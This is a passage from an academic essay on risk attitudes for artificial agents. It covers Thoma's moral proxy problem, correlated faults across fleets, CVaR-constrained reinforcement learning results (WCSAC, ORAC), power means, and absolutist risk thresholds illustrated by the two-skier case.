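Thoma uses these calculations to develop what she calls the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent that bears no responsibility itself acts as a proxy for human beings, but it is often unclear which ones. It could act for the individual user or for the kind of person who used to make such decisions. It could also act for designers and regulators, who decide how thousands of agents will behave.

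A human rescue coordinator may face a choice like Thoma's once in a career. An agent acting for this person should respect the attitudes reasonable people have towards a single choice, including risk aversion. If users' attitudes to risk differ, the agent could have an adjustable risk setting. A designer, by contrast, faces the choice repeatedly. Cautious agents will almost certainly save fewer people in total, so Thoma concludes that the designer should make each agent risk neutral. Standard training methods already do this, and in her view they implicitly reflect the designer's perspective.

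Thoma has reservations about this perspective. The agents would make choices that many people reject after careful thought, and users would have to live with the results. Governments and companies would also gain control over decisions that individuals used to make. Letting users decide respects reasonable disagreement but leads to more deaths overall. When respecting users' choices conflicts with reducing deaths, an agent cannot do both, which makes it harder for designers and users to share responsibility. It seems unfair to blame designers for the higher death toll of cautious cars, or users for a gamble that makes sense only across a whole fleet. In a shorter article on the problem, Thoma suggests that the right answer may depend on the context.

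One argument for caution concerns decisions made on behalf of others. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss Buchak's principle that, when someone's attitude to risk is unknown, one should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver whose back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to arrive late because of the repair. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle accounts for the harm of exposing people to bad outcomes but not the harm of depriving them of good ones. For example, a cautious financial adviser can cost a client a great deal of future income.

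Their objection is especially strong in the rescue case, because the people who bear the risk are neither users nor designers. Suppose that four people will be in danger and none of them knows yet who will be at which accident. Under the cautious policy, each has a one-in-four chance of being saved. Under the gamble, the chance is 3/4 × 1/2, or three in eight. All four therefore have reason to prefer the gamble, even if the centre makes this choice only once. None of them experiences the spread in the total, between three saved and none. A user's discomfort with that spread is a weak reason to lower everyone's chances, though it is a much better reason for caution when the user's own savings are at stake. The argument is weaker once people know where they are, because the person at the first accident would certainly be saved under the cautious policy and would not be saved under the gamble.

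### Does the long run bind a single choice?

Someone who accepts the gamble as a policy might still refuse it today. The economist Paul Samuelson had a colleague who disliked a single favourable bet but was willing to take a hundred. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson considered this a misreading of the law of large numbers, the theorem that averages settle down as independent events accumulate. The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* summarises his objection that if the colleague dislikes a single bet, he should refuse the hundredth after taking 99, then by the same logic the ninety-ninth, and so on back to the first. The possible loss also grows with every bet.

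The objection is serious for a person who decides afresh each time. A designer who installs a policy in advance never makes a hundredth decision, so the backward reasoning cannot start. Thoma adds that her two verdicts belong to different agents, and neither agent has to be inconsistent.

Zhao goes further and argues that even an individual should act on the policy they would choose for a long series of decisions. Otherwise they end up with a series of choices they like less than another they could have made. The decisions need not be identical, since a life contains many different risky choices. Zhao limits this argument to choices that violate no moral prohibition, including any against actively imposing risks on people, so it fits the rescue centre better than the car.

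If Zhao is right, the difference between user and designer largely disappears. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, had already argued that, under common assumptions about planning, Buchak's theory recommends nearly the same choices as the orthodox theory. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, disputes that such arguments refute theories that permit risk aversion. They disagree partly about how many of a person's decisions should be considered together. The case is simpler for designers, because they actually choose for all copies at once.

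### When all copies share a fault

Thoma explicitly assumes in her calculations that the rescues are independent. Whether this is reasonable depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the gamble fails because of ice on one road or traffic on another, good and bad luck even out. If the doubt is about the software itself, every copy may be wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, a single coin toss decides all 1,000 rescues, and the gamble saves either 3,000 people or nobody. Zhao points out that repetition then gives a cautious person no new reason to accept the gamble, because the choice is the original one with every number multiplied by 1,000.

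Intermediate cases are more realistic. Suppose the program has a one-in-six chance of a fault that makes every risky rescue fail, and that without the fault each attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Each attempt's overall chance of success is still 50 per cent. The designer could also install two different programs in 500 centres each, with independent one-in-six chances of a fault.

| How failures are linked | Average saved | Chance of saving fewer than 1,000 | Chance of saving nobody | Value with squared weight on the total |
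|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rescues | 1,500 | almost none | almost none | 1,473 |
| One program, possible shared fault | 1,500 | 17% | 17% | 1,232 |
| Two programs, separate possible faults | 1,500 | 31% | 3% | 1,271 |
| One coin toss for all | 1,500 | 50% | 50% | 750 |

A risk-neutral designer is indifferent between the four rows, because linking the failures does not change the average. But Thoma's argument was meant to persuade people who are not already risk neutral, and it relied on the near certainty of a better total. The shared fault removes that near certainty, because the one-in-six chance stays the same whether there are a thousand rescues or a million.

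A designer with the squared weight would still accept the gamble when the program has a one-in-six chance of being faulty, but would refuse the single coin toss. A designer with the more cautious weight $r(p)=p^4$ would accept the independent gambles but refuse the program with the possible shared fault. Independence had made reasonable disagreement about risk irrelevant for the designer, but it now matters again, for decisions about whole fleets. Nothing has changed for the individual user, because one rescue has a 50 per cent chance of success in every row.

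Using two programs reduces the chance of total failure from 17 to 3 per cent without lowering the average. But it makes a total below 1,000 more likely, because a fault in either program is enough to bring the total down to about 900. Whether two programs count as safer than one depends on which of these outcomes the designer most wants to avoid.

Shared faults occur in practice. In December 2023, a Waymo self-driving car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards. The Star's *Waymo recalls 444 self-driving vehicles over software error* (2024) reports that a second Waymo car hit the same truck several minutes later. Both collisions happened at low speed and injured nobody. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024), a software error could cause the cars to wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle. The collisions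 show that a second copy may fail where the first did before there is time to correct the error. This case is not enough to establish how strongly failures are linked across a fleet, because the cars shared the unusual situation as well as the software.

The same kind of error could occur in the lane case. Changing lanes kills fewer people on average than staying only if the real chance of a fatal crash is below 0.15 per cent. If the real chance is 0.2 per cent, but all the cars use the same lower estimate because they underestimate the speed of approaching traffic, each car could correctly maximise its expected score given that estimate by changing lanes. But 100,000 lane changes would then kill about 400 people, compared with 300 if the cars had stayed.

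Shared software also lets a designer correct every copy. Waymo installed new software in all its vehicles between late December and January, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck*. The damage from a shared fault therefore depends on how many episodes the copies complete before someone notices it. A designer can keep that number small by introducing a policy in a few places first. If 20 rescue centres try the faulty program, all 20 risky rescues fail. With a sound program, that would happen by chance in about one such trial in 90 million. The designer can then withdraw the faulty program before the other 980 centres use it.

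## Training against the worst episodes

Besides introducing a policy in a few places first, designers can address the worst episodes during training by limiting CVaR instead of average harm. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) compares agents trained in both ways. Its simplest task is a maze.

### The guarded maze

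The agent starts in the lower left of a grid and has to reach a goal. It loses a point for each of its first 32 steps and earns 16 points at the goal, so a short path scores higher than a long one. The long path always causes 4 units of harm. The short path normally causes 2 units, but it causes 20 if a guard is present, and the agent can't see the guard in advance. McCarthy and colleagues set a limit of 5 units and tested two probabilities of a guard being present.

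| Path | Average harm | CVaR, worst twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| Short, guard in 10% of episodes | 3.8 | 20 |
| Short, guard in 15% of episodes | 4.7 | 20 |
| Long | 4 | 4 |

SAC-Lagrangian, an agent that only had to keep its average harm within the limit, took the short path in all ten training runs at both probabilities. A limit on harm in the worst twentieth of episodes allows only the long path.

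When the guard appears in 10 per cent of episodes, the long path does more harm in total. A thousand trips cause about 3,800 units of harm on the short path and 4,000 on the long one. When the guard appears in 15 per cent, the short path causes 4,700, so the long path is better both on average and in the worst episodes. The two paths cause the same average harm when the guard appears in one episode in nine.

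### How the agent learns

The standard algorithm for this kind of limit is worst-case soft actor-critic, or WCSAC, which Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, built by changing one part of SAC-Lagrangian. The "actor" is the policy, and the "critics" are neural networks that predict what will follow from an action. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy and stores every action together with the reward and harm that followed.
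2. One set of critics learns to predict future reward. Another learns to predict future harm as a bell curve with mean $Q$ and variance $V$.
3. The algorithm computes the average harm in the worst share $\alpha$ of that curve, $\Gamma = Q + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V}$, where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.
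4. It shifts the policy towards actions with more predicted reward and less $\kappa\Gamma$, where $\kappa$ is a penalty.
5. It raises $\kappa$ if $\Gamma$ is above the limit and lowers it if $\Gamma$ is below.

SAC-Lagrangian uses $Q$ in place of $\Gamma$. Suppose two actions both cause an average of 10 units of harm, with standard deviations of 2 and 10. SAC-Lagrangian penalises them equally. For the worst tenth of episodes, $\Gamma$ is about 13.5 for the first action and 27.5 for the second, so under a limit of 15 only the second raises the penalty.

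Assuming that harm follows a bell curve can underestimate harm in the worst episodes. On the short path with a 10 per cent guard, harm has a standard deviation of 5.4, and the formula gives 14.9 for harm in the worst twentieth of episodes, when the true figure is 20. In a later version of their work, Yang, Simão and colleagues warn of this problem and test a more conservative critic that predicts harm at many separate percentiles. McCarthy and colleagues use critics of this type.

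Even so, WCSAC found the long path in only six of ten runs with the 15 per cent guard and three of ten with the 10 per cent guard. It could get stuck and take neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it hardly explored the long path because it overestimated the harm there. Their algorithm, ORAC, keeps the same limit but trains several harm critics. While collecting data, it favours actions that look good on an optimistic reading of the critics' disagreements. ORAC found the long path in all ten runs with the 15 per cent guard and eight of ten with the 10 per cent guard.

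### Results in larger tasks

McCarthy and colleagues also tested a robot that has to reach a position, another that has to press buttons, and an agent that manages a building's electricity for a month. In the building, harm means departing from a comfortable temperature, and reward falls as the building draws more power from the grid. Power cuts are rare and random, and a cautious agent should save energy in its battery for them.

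| Task and limit | Agent | Reward | Average harm | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, 10 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 31.0 |
| | WCSAC | 32.1 | 3.9 | 10.6 |
| | ORAC | 32.8 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| Buttons, 10 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 36.1 |
| | WCSAC | 10.1 | 4.7 | 11.4 |
| | ORAC | 11.2 | 4.7 | 12.7 |
| Building, 720 | SAC-Lagrangian | −605.9 | 772.6 | 861.2 |
| | WCSAC | −1,417.6 | 623.3 | 699.7 |
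| | ORAC | −1,299.3 | 629.6 | 702.8 |

(CVaR covers the worst quarter of episodes for the robots and the worst twentieth for the building.)

Compared with SAC-Lagrangian, ORAC earned 7 per cent less reward in the position task and 23 per cent less in the button task, and it more than doubled the building's penalty for using the grid, but its worst episodes were much less harmful. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its own limit on average harm in all three tasks, so the comparison doesn't show what enforcing that limit would achieve. The harm that remained under ORAC was also no less concentrated. In the position task, harm in the worst quarter of episodes was twice the average under SAC-Lagrangian and about 2.6 times the average under ORAC. During power cuts, ORAC let the temperature leave the comfortable range only about a tenth less often than SAC-Lagrangian.

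The original WCSAC experiment is cleaner in this respect because SAC-Lagrangian did meet its limit of 15. Its average harm was 14.3, but its worst tenth of test runs averaged 141.8, so nearly all its harm fell in those runs. An agent that ignored harm had a higher overall average, 21.7, but its worst tenth averaged only 56.5. WCSAC reduced the average for the worst tenth to 14.3, but its return fell to −0.43, compared with 0.27 for SAC-Lagrangian and 0.97 for the agent that ignored harm. Yang and colleagues trained each agent only three times, on a single fixed layout.

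Later tests gave mixed results. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, adjust the penalty using the CVaR of recent episodes and report the lowest cost in seven of ten tasks, but *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* points out that these costs are averages. It also reports results from retraining WCSAC on four simulated walkers and runners with a cost limit of 25. For two of them, the worst tenth of episodes stayed within the limit in every run. On one of those two, WCSAC had a return of −683, while another agent whose worst tenth also stayed within the limit had a return of 2,656. For a one-legged hopper, the worst tenth had an average cost of 180.

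In the same paper, none of the methods kept the worst tenth within the limit when a robot had to steer between many obstacles. As the penalties grew in the position task, return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth stayed above about 130. McCarthy and colleagues did far better on a version of this task, but their episodes had 400 steps instead of 1,000, they trained five times as long, and they judged the worst quarter instead of the worst tenth. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* also found that SAC-Lagrangian could keep the tail safe on two of the locomotion tasks when trained towards an average of 5 or 10 instead of 25. Each of those tests used one training run, but the results suggest that designers can sometimes protect the worst episodes without CVaR in the objective.

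### Why the worst outcome might decide

The best-known moral argument for judging options by their worst outcome comes from Rawls. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. He argued that they should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought maximin was rational only when people have little basis for estimating probabilities, can accept the cautious option and care little about gaining more, and could find the result of any alternative unacceptable. He later gave the lack of probabilities a minor role. He also stressed that the choice is made once and for all.

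Rawls's argument fits the maze if 4 units of harm are tolerable, 20 are not, and a few extra points of reward hardly matter. It fits the building less well, because the cautious policy draws much more power from the grid. The argument is also weaker for an agent whose episodes repeat, because the harms add up, whereas Rawls's people choose only once. It is most persuasive for harms that would prevent any further episodes, such as a fire that destroys the building and kills everyone in it.

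The economist John Harsanyi objected that people in Rawls's situation would choose the highest average utility instead. Someone who knows only that she will be affected by one of a thousand trips through the maze, with a 10 per cent guard, can expect 3.8 units of harm on the short path and 4 on the long one. If she is risk neutral, she has no reason to ask for the long path.

Another reason is precaution, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify protection before anyone has established how probable it is. This matters for learning agents because estimates of rare events are often poor. If designers believe that the guard appears in 10 per cent of episodes and the true figure is 30 per cent, the short path causes 7.4 units on average, while the long path still causes 4. Precaution therefore supports giving bad outcomes extra weight where the estimates are weak, but it does not determine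 how much reward to give up for this protection.

### What the maximum ignores

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) notes that some training methods optimise the worst case directly. Ranking policies strictly by their worst episode has unacceptable results. Suppose one policy commits eight violations in one of 1,000 episodes and none in the rest, while another commits seven in every episode. The second policy ranks higher because its worst episode has fewer violations, even though it commits 7,000 in total and the first commits eight.

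The rule also handles probability badly. Suppose one policy causes a disaster with probability one in a million per episode and another with probability one in a hundred, and the disasters are equally bad. If the rule uses the worst possible outcome, the two policies are tied from the start. If it uses the worst outcome so far, the chance that a disaster has happened after $N$ episodes is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the probability per episode. After 1,000 episodes, this is 0.1 per cent for the safer policy and more than 99.99 per cent for the other. After ten million, it is above 99.99 per cent for both, so the rule almost certainly no longer distinguishes them, even though the safer policy has caused about ten disasters and the other about 100,000.

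A defender of the maximum could break ties by comparing the second-worst episodes, then the third-worst, and so on. This rule would rank a policy with ten disasters above one with 100,000. In the earlier comparison, it would still rank the policy with 7,000 violations above the one with eight, because their worst episodes are not tied.

### A scale from the average to the maximum

Power means avoid the jump from counting everything equally to counting only the worst. They raise each episode's violations to a power $p$ of at least 1, average the results, and take the $p$-th root:

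$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ the power mean is the ordinary average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. The table shows the power means for the three agents from the first example: A (one violation in every episode), B (eight violations in one episode out of ten) and C (one violation in one episode out of five).

| Exponent $p$ | A | B | C |
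|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1.107 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.53 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.35 | 0.85 |
| Maximum | 1 | 8 | 1 |

A's score is always 1 and B's is $8 \times 10^{-1/p}$. They are equal when $8^p = 10$, so $p = \ln 10/\ln 8$, or about 1.11. Above that exponent A is the better agent, so a slight departure from the average ($p = 1$) is enough to reverse the ranking.

With exponent $p$, an episode with eight violations counts as much as $8^p$ episodes with one violation each, which is eight episodes when $p=1$, 64 when $p=2$ and 512 when $p=3$. Designers can ask which of these exchange rates they would defend morally. For every finite exponent, more frequent disasters of the same size make the score worse, so the one-in-a-million policy remains better than the one-in-a-hundred policy however long they run.

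### Harm outside the tail and the choice of cut-off

CVaR is a different compromise. It depends on how often bad outcomes happen within the worst share of episodes, but not on anything outside that share. In the maze, reducing the guard's frequency from 15 to 5 per cent would prevent 1,800 units of harm in 1,000 trips on the short path, but the CVaR for the worst twentieth would remain 20.

The simplest reply is to limit the average as well. Another is to use a spectral risk measure, which weights all episodes and gives worse ones heavier weights. CVaR is the special case in which the weight jumps from zero to a constant at the cut-off. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares whole distributions. Its constraint, first-order stochastic dominance, requires that the trained policy exceed any given level of harm no more often than a reference policy does. C is better than A by this test,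 but A and B cannot be ranked, because A more often has at least one violation and B more often has more than one. A rule that avoids a cut-off can therefore fail to rank policies in exactly the cases that designers disagree about.

How much the cut-off matters depends on the case. With a 10 per cent guard, the short path meets the limit of 5 only if the "worst share" covers at least 60 per cent of episodes, so designers will choose the long path at any cut-off between 1 and 50 per cent. For A and B, changing the cut-off can reverse the ranking. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* describes a policy that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so users can set the level of caution after training. Someone still has to choose the level, but they can first see what they would give up at each one.

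### Too few bad episodes to learn from

A hundred test episodes contain only ten in the worst tenth and one in the worst hundredth. If a disaster has a one in a thousand chance of occurring in each episode, there is about a 90% chance that the test will miss it. Training has the same problem. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) explains that the noise in CVaR-based updates can grow in inverse proportion to the share of episodes counted, so it could be ten times as great for the worst hundredth as for the worst tenth.

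One remedy, used in WCSAC and *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, is to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes and calculate CVaR from it. Every episode then contributes information, but the result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, as when the bell curve gave 14.9 instead of 20. Hou and colleagues instead train five harm critics on different random selections of the data and make the policy avoid actions for which the critics' estimates differ. They state that this difference does not measure the probability of a disaster or guarantee safety. If a danger never occurs in the data and resembles nothing in it, all five critics may rate it harmless.

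### A plan the agent would later revise

A plan can also be the best choice under CVaR at the start of an episode but not halfway through. Suppose only one trip in ten leads to the guarded maze and the other nine are harmless. The guard is present in a tenth of the maze trips, and the designers want to minimize CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes.

| When the agent evaluates | Short path | Long path | Better by CVaR |
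|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 3.8 | 4 | Short |
| At the maze | 20 | 4 | Long |

Before the trip, the worst tenth of all trips is the set that leads to the maze. Their average harm is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 on the short path and 4 on the long path, so the agent plans to take the short one. If it reaches the maze and applies the same rule there, the worst tenth of the remaining possibilities on the short path is the case with the guard, so it now prefers the long path. It has learned nothing surprising, since it knew from the start that it would choose a path only if it reached the maze. If it switches every time, its CVaR as judged before the trip rises from 3.8 to 4.

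*Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) reports that critics regard such reversals as a typical example of irrational behaviour. The reversals also rule out dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its last step and needs later choices to fit earlier plans. According to *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), an agent prone to them may break its earlier resolutions or need burdensome measures to keep them.

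Designers can avoid the reversal by fixing the policy in advance, so that the agent never evaluates its plan again. This works if they really care about the worst tenth of all trips. But the fixed policy may be hard to explain to the person in the maze, who faces a one-in-ten chance of 20 units of harm and gains nothing from the nine harmless trips.

Alternatively, the agent can change the share of worst outcomes it averages over as events unfold. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes earlier work that makes CVaR consistent in this way. In the example, every maze trip already belongs to the worst tenth, so at the maze the agent should average over all possible outcomes from there. It then gets 3.8 and 4 again and keeps to the short path.

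The third approach stops using the CVaR of the whole trip. Instead, the agent applies CVaR at the last step, treats the result as the harm of reaching that point, and applies CVaR again one step earlier. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) uses a family of such step-by-step measures. Under these measures, the harm from the maze is 20 on the short path and 4 on the long one, both before the trip and at the maze, so the agent consistently takes the long path. But the agent would meet the guard on only one trip in a hundred, and 20 is no longer the average harm in the worst tenth of trips. Designers who had agreed on a worst tenth would in effect be applying a stricter standard.

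The average, the maximum and the power means need none of these repairs. At both points, the short path is better under the average, and the long path is better under the maximum and under the power mean with $p = 2$. A power mean ranks policies by the average of $V^p$, so the harmless trips add the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cannot change the order.

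## A prohibition under risk: the two skiers

CVaR, the maximum and the power means all rank policies by the harm they do. Absolutists think that killing an innocent person is wrong whatever good it would bring about, so they want a rule that excludes certain acts however they rank. But agents seldom know what their acts will do, so absolutists also have to say how the prohibition applies to an act that might kill an innocent person but probably won't.

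### One skier, then two

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) raised the problem with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people unless a marksman shoots him. The marksman believes that he ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save the victims, but must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. He can't tell whether this skier knows about the people below. Suppose he puts the chance that the skier is innocent at 4 per cent.

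*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) sets out three ways to apply an absolute prohibition in such cases. One is to prohibit every act that has any chance of killing an innocent person. The marksman would then have to let ten people die, even if the chance were one in a billion. The same rule would forbid driving a friend to the airport, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, because every drive could kill a pedestrian. It can also leave a robot without any permissible action, because even standing still could block someone's escape from a fire.

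Alternatively, the prohibition could apply only when the agent is certain to break it. The marksman would then be allowed to shoot a skier who was 99 per cent likely to be innocent, provided enough lives depended on it. Since hardly anything is certain, such a prohibition would almost never apply.

That leaves a threshold between 0 and 1. If the chance of killing an innocent person is above the threshold, the act is wrong whatever its benefits; if it is below, good enough consequences can justify the act. With a threshold of 5 per cent, the marksman may shoot. Critics object that any particular figure is arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, asks why someone may go to a ball game if there is a 27 per cent chance that going breaks a promise, but not if the chance is 28 per cent. This objection is modest by itself, since speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and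 still useful.

A second skier causes more trouble. He is on another path, he will kill another ten people, and he too has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the first. The marksman may shoot either one. If he shoots both, the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

$$1 - 0.96^2 = 0.0784,$$

or 7.84 per cent, which is above the threshold. So he may shoot the first skier and he may shoot the second, but he may not shoot them both.

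Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is appropriate whether or not one does the other, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" condition excludes cases like that of a bomb technician who can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but sets it off by cutting both. The marksman's two shots do not interact in this way, because shooting one skier does not make the other more likely to be innocent.

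The absolutist could reply that the threshold applies to each shot separately, so shooting both skiers is permissible. But suppose the marksman could kill both with one bullet. That single act would have a 7.84 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, so the threshold would forbid it. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets determines whether he may kill both skiers.

### From two shots to a thousand episodes

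A learning agent faces the marksman's problem across many episodes. If each of $n$ independent episodes carries a risk $p$ of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is $1-(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for the rare disasters above. A designer can also set a threshold $t$ for the risk over the agent's whole lifetime and calculate the risk allowed in each episode, which is $1-(1-t)^{1/n}$ if it is the same for every episode.

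| Episodes | Chance of a violation if each episode carries 1% | Risk per episode under a 5% lifetime threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.51% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.051% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.0051% |

These thresholds concern the probability of a violation, whereas the per-episode limits in earlier sections concerned the amount of harm in an episode.

The marksman intends to kill a person and doubts only whether that person is innocent, while a delivery robot that knocks someone over does so by accident. Some absolutists, following the doctrine of double effect, forbid only intended harm. They could exclude the robot's collisions from the absolute prohibition and weigh them against its benefits. As Huemer points out, this doesn't help with the skiers, because the marksman still has to know at what probability of innocence he may no longer shoot. Designers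 who also want to prohibit accidental injuries face the full problem of accumulation.

With a lifetime threshold of 5 per cent, an agent that runs a 1 per cent risk each time can complete only five episodes. What it may do therefore depends on what it has already done. If the marksman has shot one skier who had a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, he may shoot the next only if that skier's chance of being innocent is below about 1 per cent. If it is higher, the second group of ten people would die because another group needed help earlier.

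Huemer finds similar results in criminal justice, where the absolute prohibition is on punishing the innocent. A jury that would normally convict at 95 per cent certainty might need 99 per cent because it had already convicted someone who had a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. He also imagines courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, which is one in 20,000 if the threshold is 5 per cent. Yet if each conviction carried nearly that much risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 5 per cent after just over a thousand convictions, so a large country would soon have to stop punishing anyone.

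It is also unclear whose lifetime should count. If 100 robots each complete 1,000 episodes and the 5 per cent threshold covers the whole fleet, each episode may carry a risk of only about one in two million. If the threshold covers each robot separately, the owner can retire a robot that has used up its allowance and start an identical copy. The people in its way face the same danger as before, which suggests that an agent's lifetime is the wrong unit.

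A threshold for each episode avoids these problems, but it doesn't limit the total across episodes. An agent that runs a 1 per cent risk in each of 1,000 episodes never exceeds a 5 per cent threshold, yet it will commit ten violations on average. Lazar describes the general worry in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*. It seems fine to run a tiny risk of killing someone on a drive to buy popcorn, but if enough people make such choices often enough, somebody is sure to die for trivial benefits. He asks whether absolutists who allow for risk have in effect given up their view over the long run.

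In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach illustrates the problem with a society that can improve its future happiness by running a small risk every week that a child will live in torture. Each week's risk is below the threshold, but over time the combined risk exceeds it. Lee-Stronach then proves that the problem affects every rule that judges an act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. No such rule can at once give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid others that fall short of certainty, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. This is because permitted risks can add up to the same prospect as a single act that the rule forbids.

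All these calculations assume that episodes are independent. Suppose instead there is a 1 per cent chance that a policy has a fault which makes it injure someone in every episode. Over 100 episodes the expected number of injuries is still one, but the chance of any injury stays at 1 per cent. A lifetime threshold of 5 per cent would therefore permit this agent, which has a small chance of causing a hundred injuries, and rule out the agent with independent risks, which has a large chance of causing one or two. An absolutist who regards each injury as a separate wrong has no reason to prefer that injuries be clustered in this way.

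### A threshold for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) replied to Smith and Jackson that constraints protect individuals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their proposal, an agent must keep the risk to each person below the threshold, and the overall chance of wronging someone doesn't matter. Each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent and killed, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or with two. The rationale is that a constraint depends on what a person is entitled to object to, and aiming at the second skier as well doesn't strengthen the first skier's objection.

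For a learning agent, it now matters who is exposed to the risk. Suppose 100 independent episodes each carry a 1 per cent risk of seriously injuring one person.

| | One person bears all 100 risks | 100 people bear one risk each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected injuries | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one injury | 63% | 63% |
| Highest risk to any one person | 63% | 1% |
| Within a 5% threshold for the whole series | no | no |
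| Within a 5% threshold for each person | no | yes |

The total, the mean and the lifetime threshold all treat the two columns alike. Many people would not, and they have a good argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A hundred customers who each receive parcels and bear the risk of one delivery could accept such a system, but a neighbour who never orders anything and bears the risk of all hundred deliveries could not.

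But the two-skier problem returns whenever the agent endangers the same person more than once. Five episodes expose her to a combined risk of 4.9 per cent, and a sixth, no more dangerous than the others, takes her over the threshold. Huemer concedes that repeated risks to one person are rarer than risks spread over many people, but they are normal for a robot that works in one building. If there are 50 residents and each trip puts one of them at a 1 per cent risk, the robot can make 250 trips before anyone has been exposed more than five times. By then the chance that it has injured somebody is 92 per cent. It must then stop, but its owner could move it to another building and start again.

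Huemer also attacks the proposal where it seems strongest, in cases with many people. He imagines a soldier in a just war and a threshold of 10 per cent. The soldier can end the war, and save many more lives than it costs, in any of three ways:

- He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian.
- He can bomb a building with 500 people in it. There is a 10 per cent chance that all of them are innocent civilians and a 90 per cent chance that all are combatants.
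- He can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, which will kill a million innocent people.

The expected numbers of innocent deaths are about 0.1, 50 and one million. Yet only the shooting exposes anyone to a risk above 10 per cent. If the soldier had to choose between the shooting and the missile, the threshold would require the missile.

Designers could exploit the same gap without meaning any harm. If a robot's route puts some residents above the threshold, the software can rotate the robot through more streets until everyone is below the threshold, and just as many people will get hurt. A designer could prevent this by also capping the expected number of injuries across all residents. That cap adds together the harms of different people, which the individualist reply was meant to avoid. I don't think this is a great loss unless the aim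 is to defend strict absolutism, because a threshold for each person is useful alongside a limit on the total but dangerous as a replacement for it.

### A threshold for each choice

Tarsney tries to show that a threshold needn't be arbitrary. His argument uses stochastic dominance, the test by which agent C beat agent A. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket dominates because both tickets have an even chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2.

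He applies this to a man who wants to see a ball game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. For an absolutist about promises, breaking one is the worst outcome and keeping one is the best. In between are helping without having promised and, somewhat better, seeing the game without having promised. If the chance that he promised is 50 per cent, these are his chances of reaching each level:

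| | Breaking a promise, or better | Helping with no promise, or better | Seeing the game with no promise, or better | Keeping a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He helps | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| He goes to the game | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Helping dominates, so he ought to help. If the chance of a promise is 49 per cent, neither option dominates, because the game has a 51 per cent chance of reaching the level in the fourth column and helping has only a 49 per cent chance. The 50 per cent threshold follows from the ranking of the outcomes, so nobody has to pick it. It falls to 40 per cent if there is a one-in-three chance that his team loses and spoils his afternoon.

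A threshold of 50 per cent is very lax when lives are at stake. Tarsney admits that a judge should hardly feel free to punish a defendant who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. He presents the result as a minimum that absolutists may tighten for other reasons, but they would then have to defend any tighter figure separately. Dominance also doesn't remove the problem of the two skiers. If each has a 30 per cent chance of being innocent, the chance that at least one is innocent is 51 per cent, which is above the threshold.

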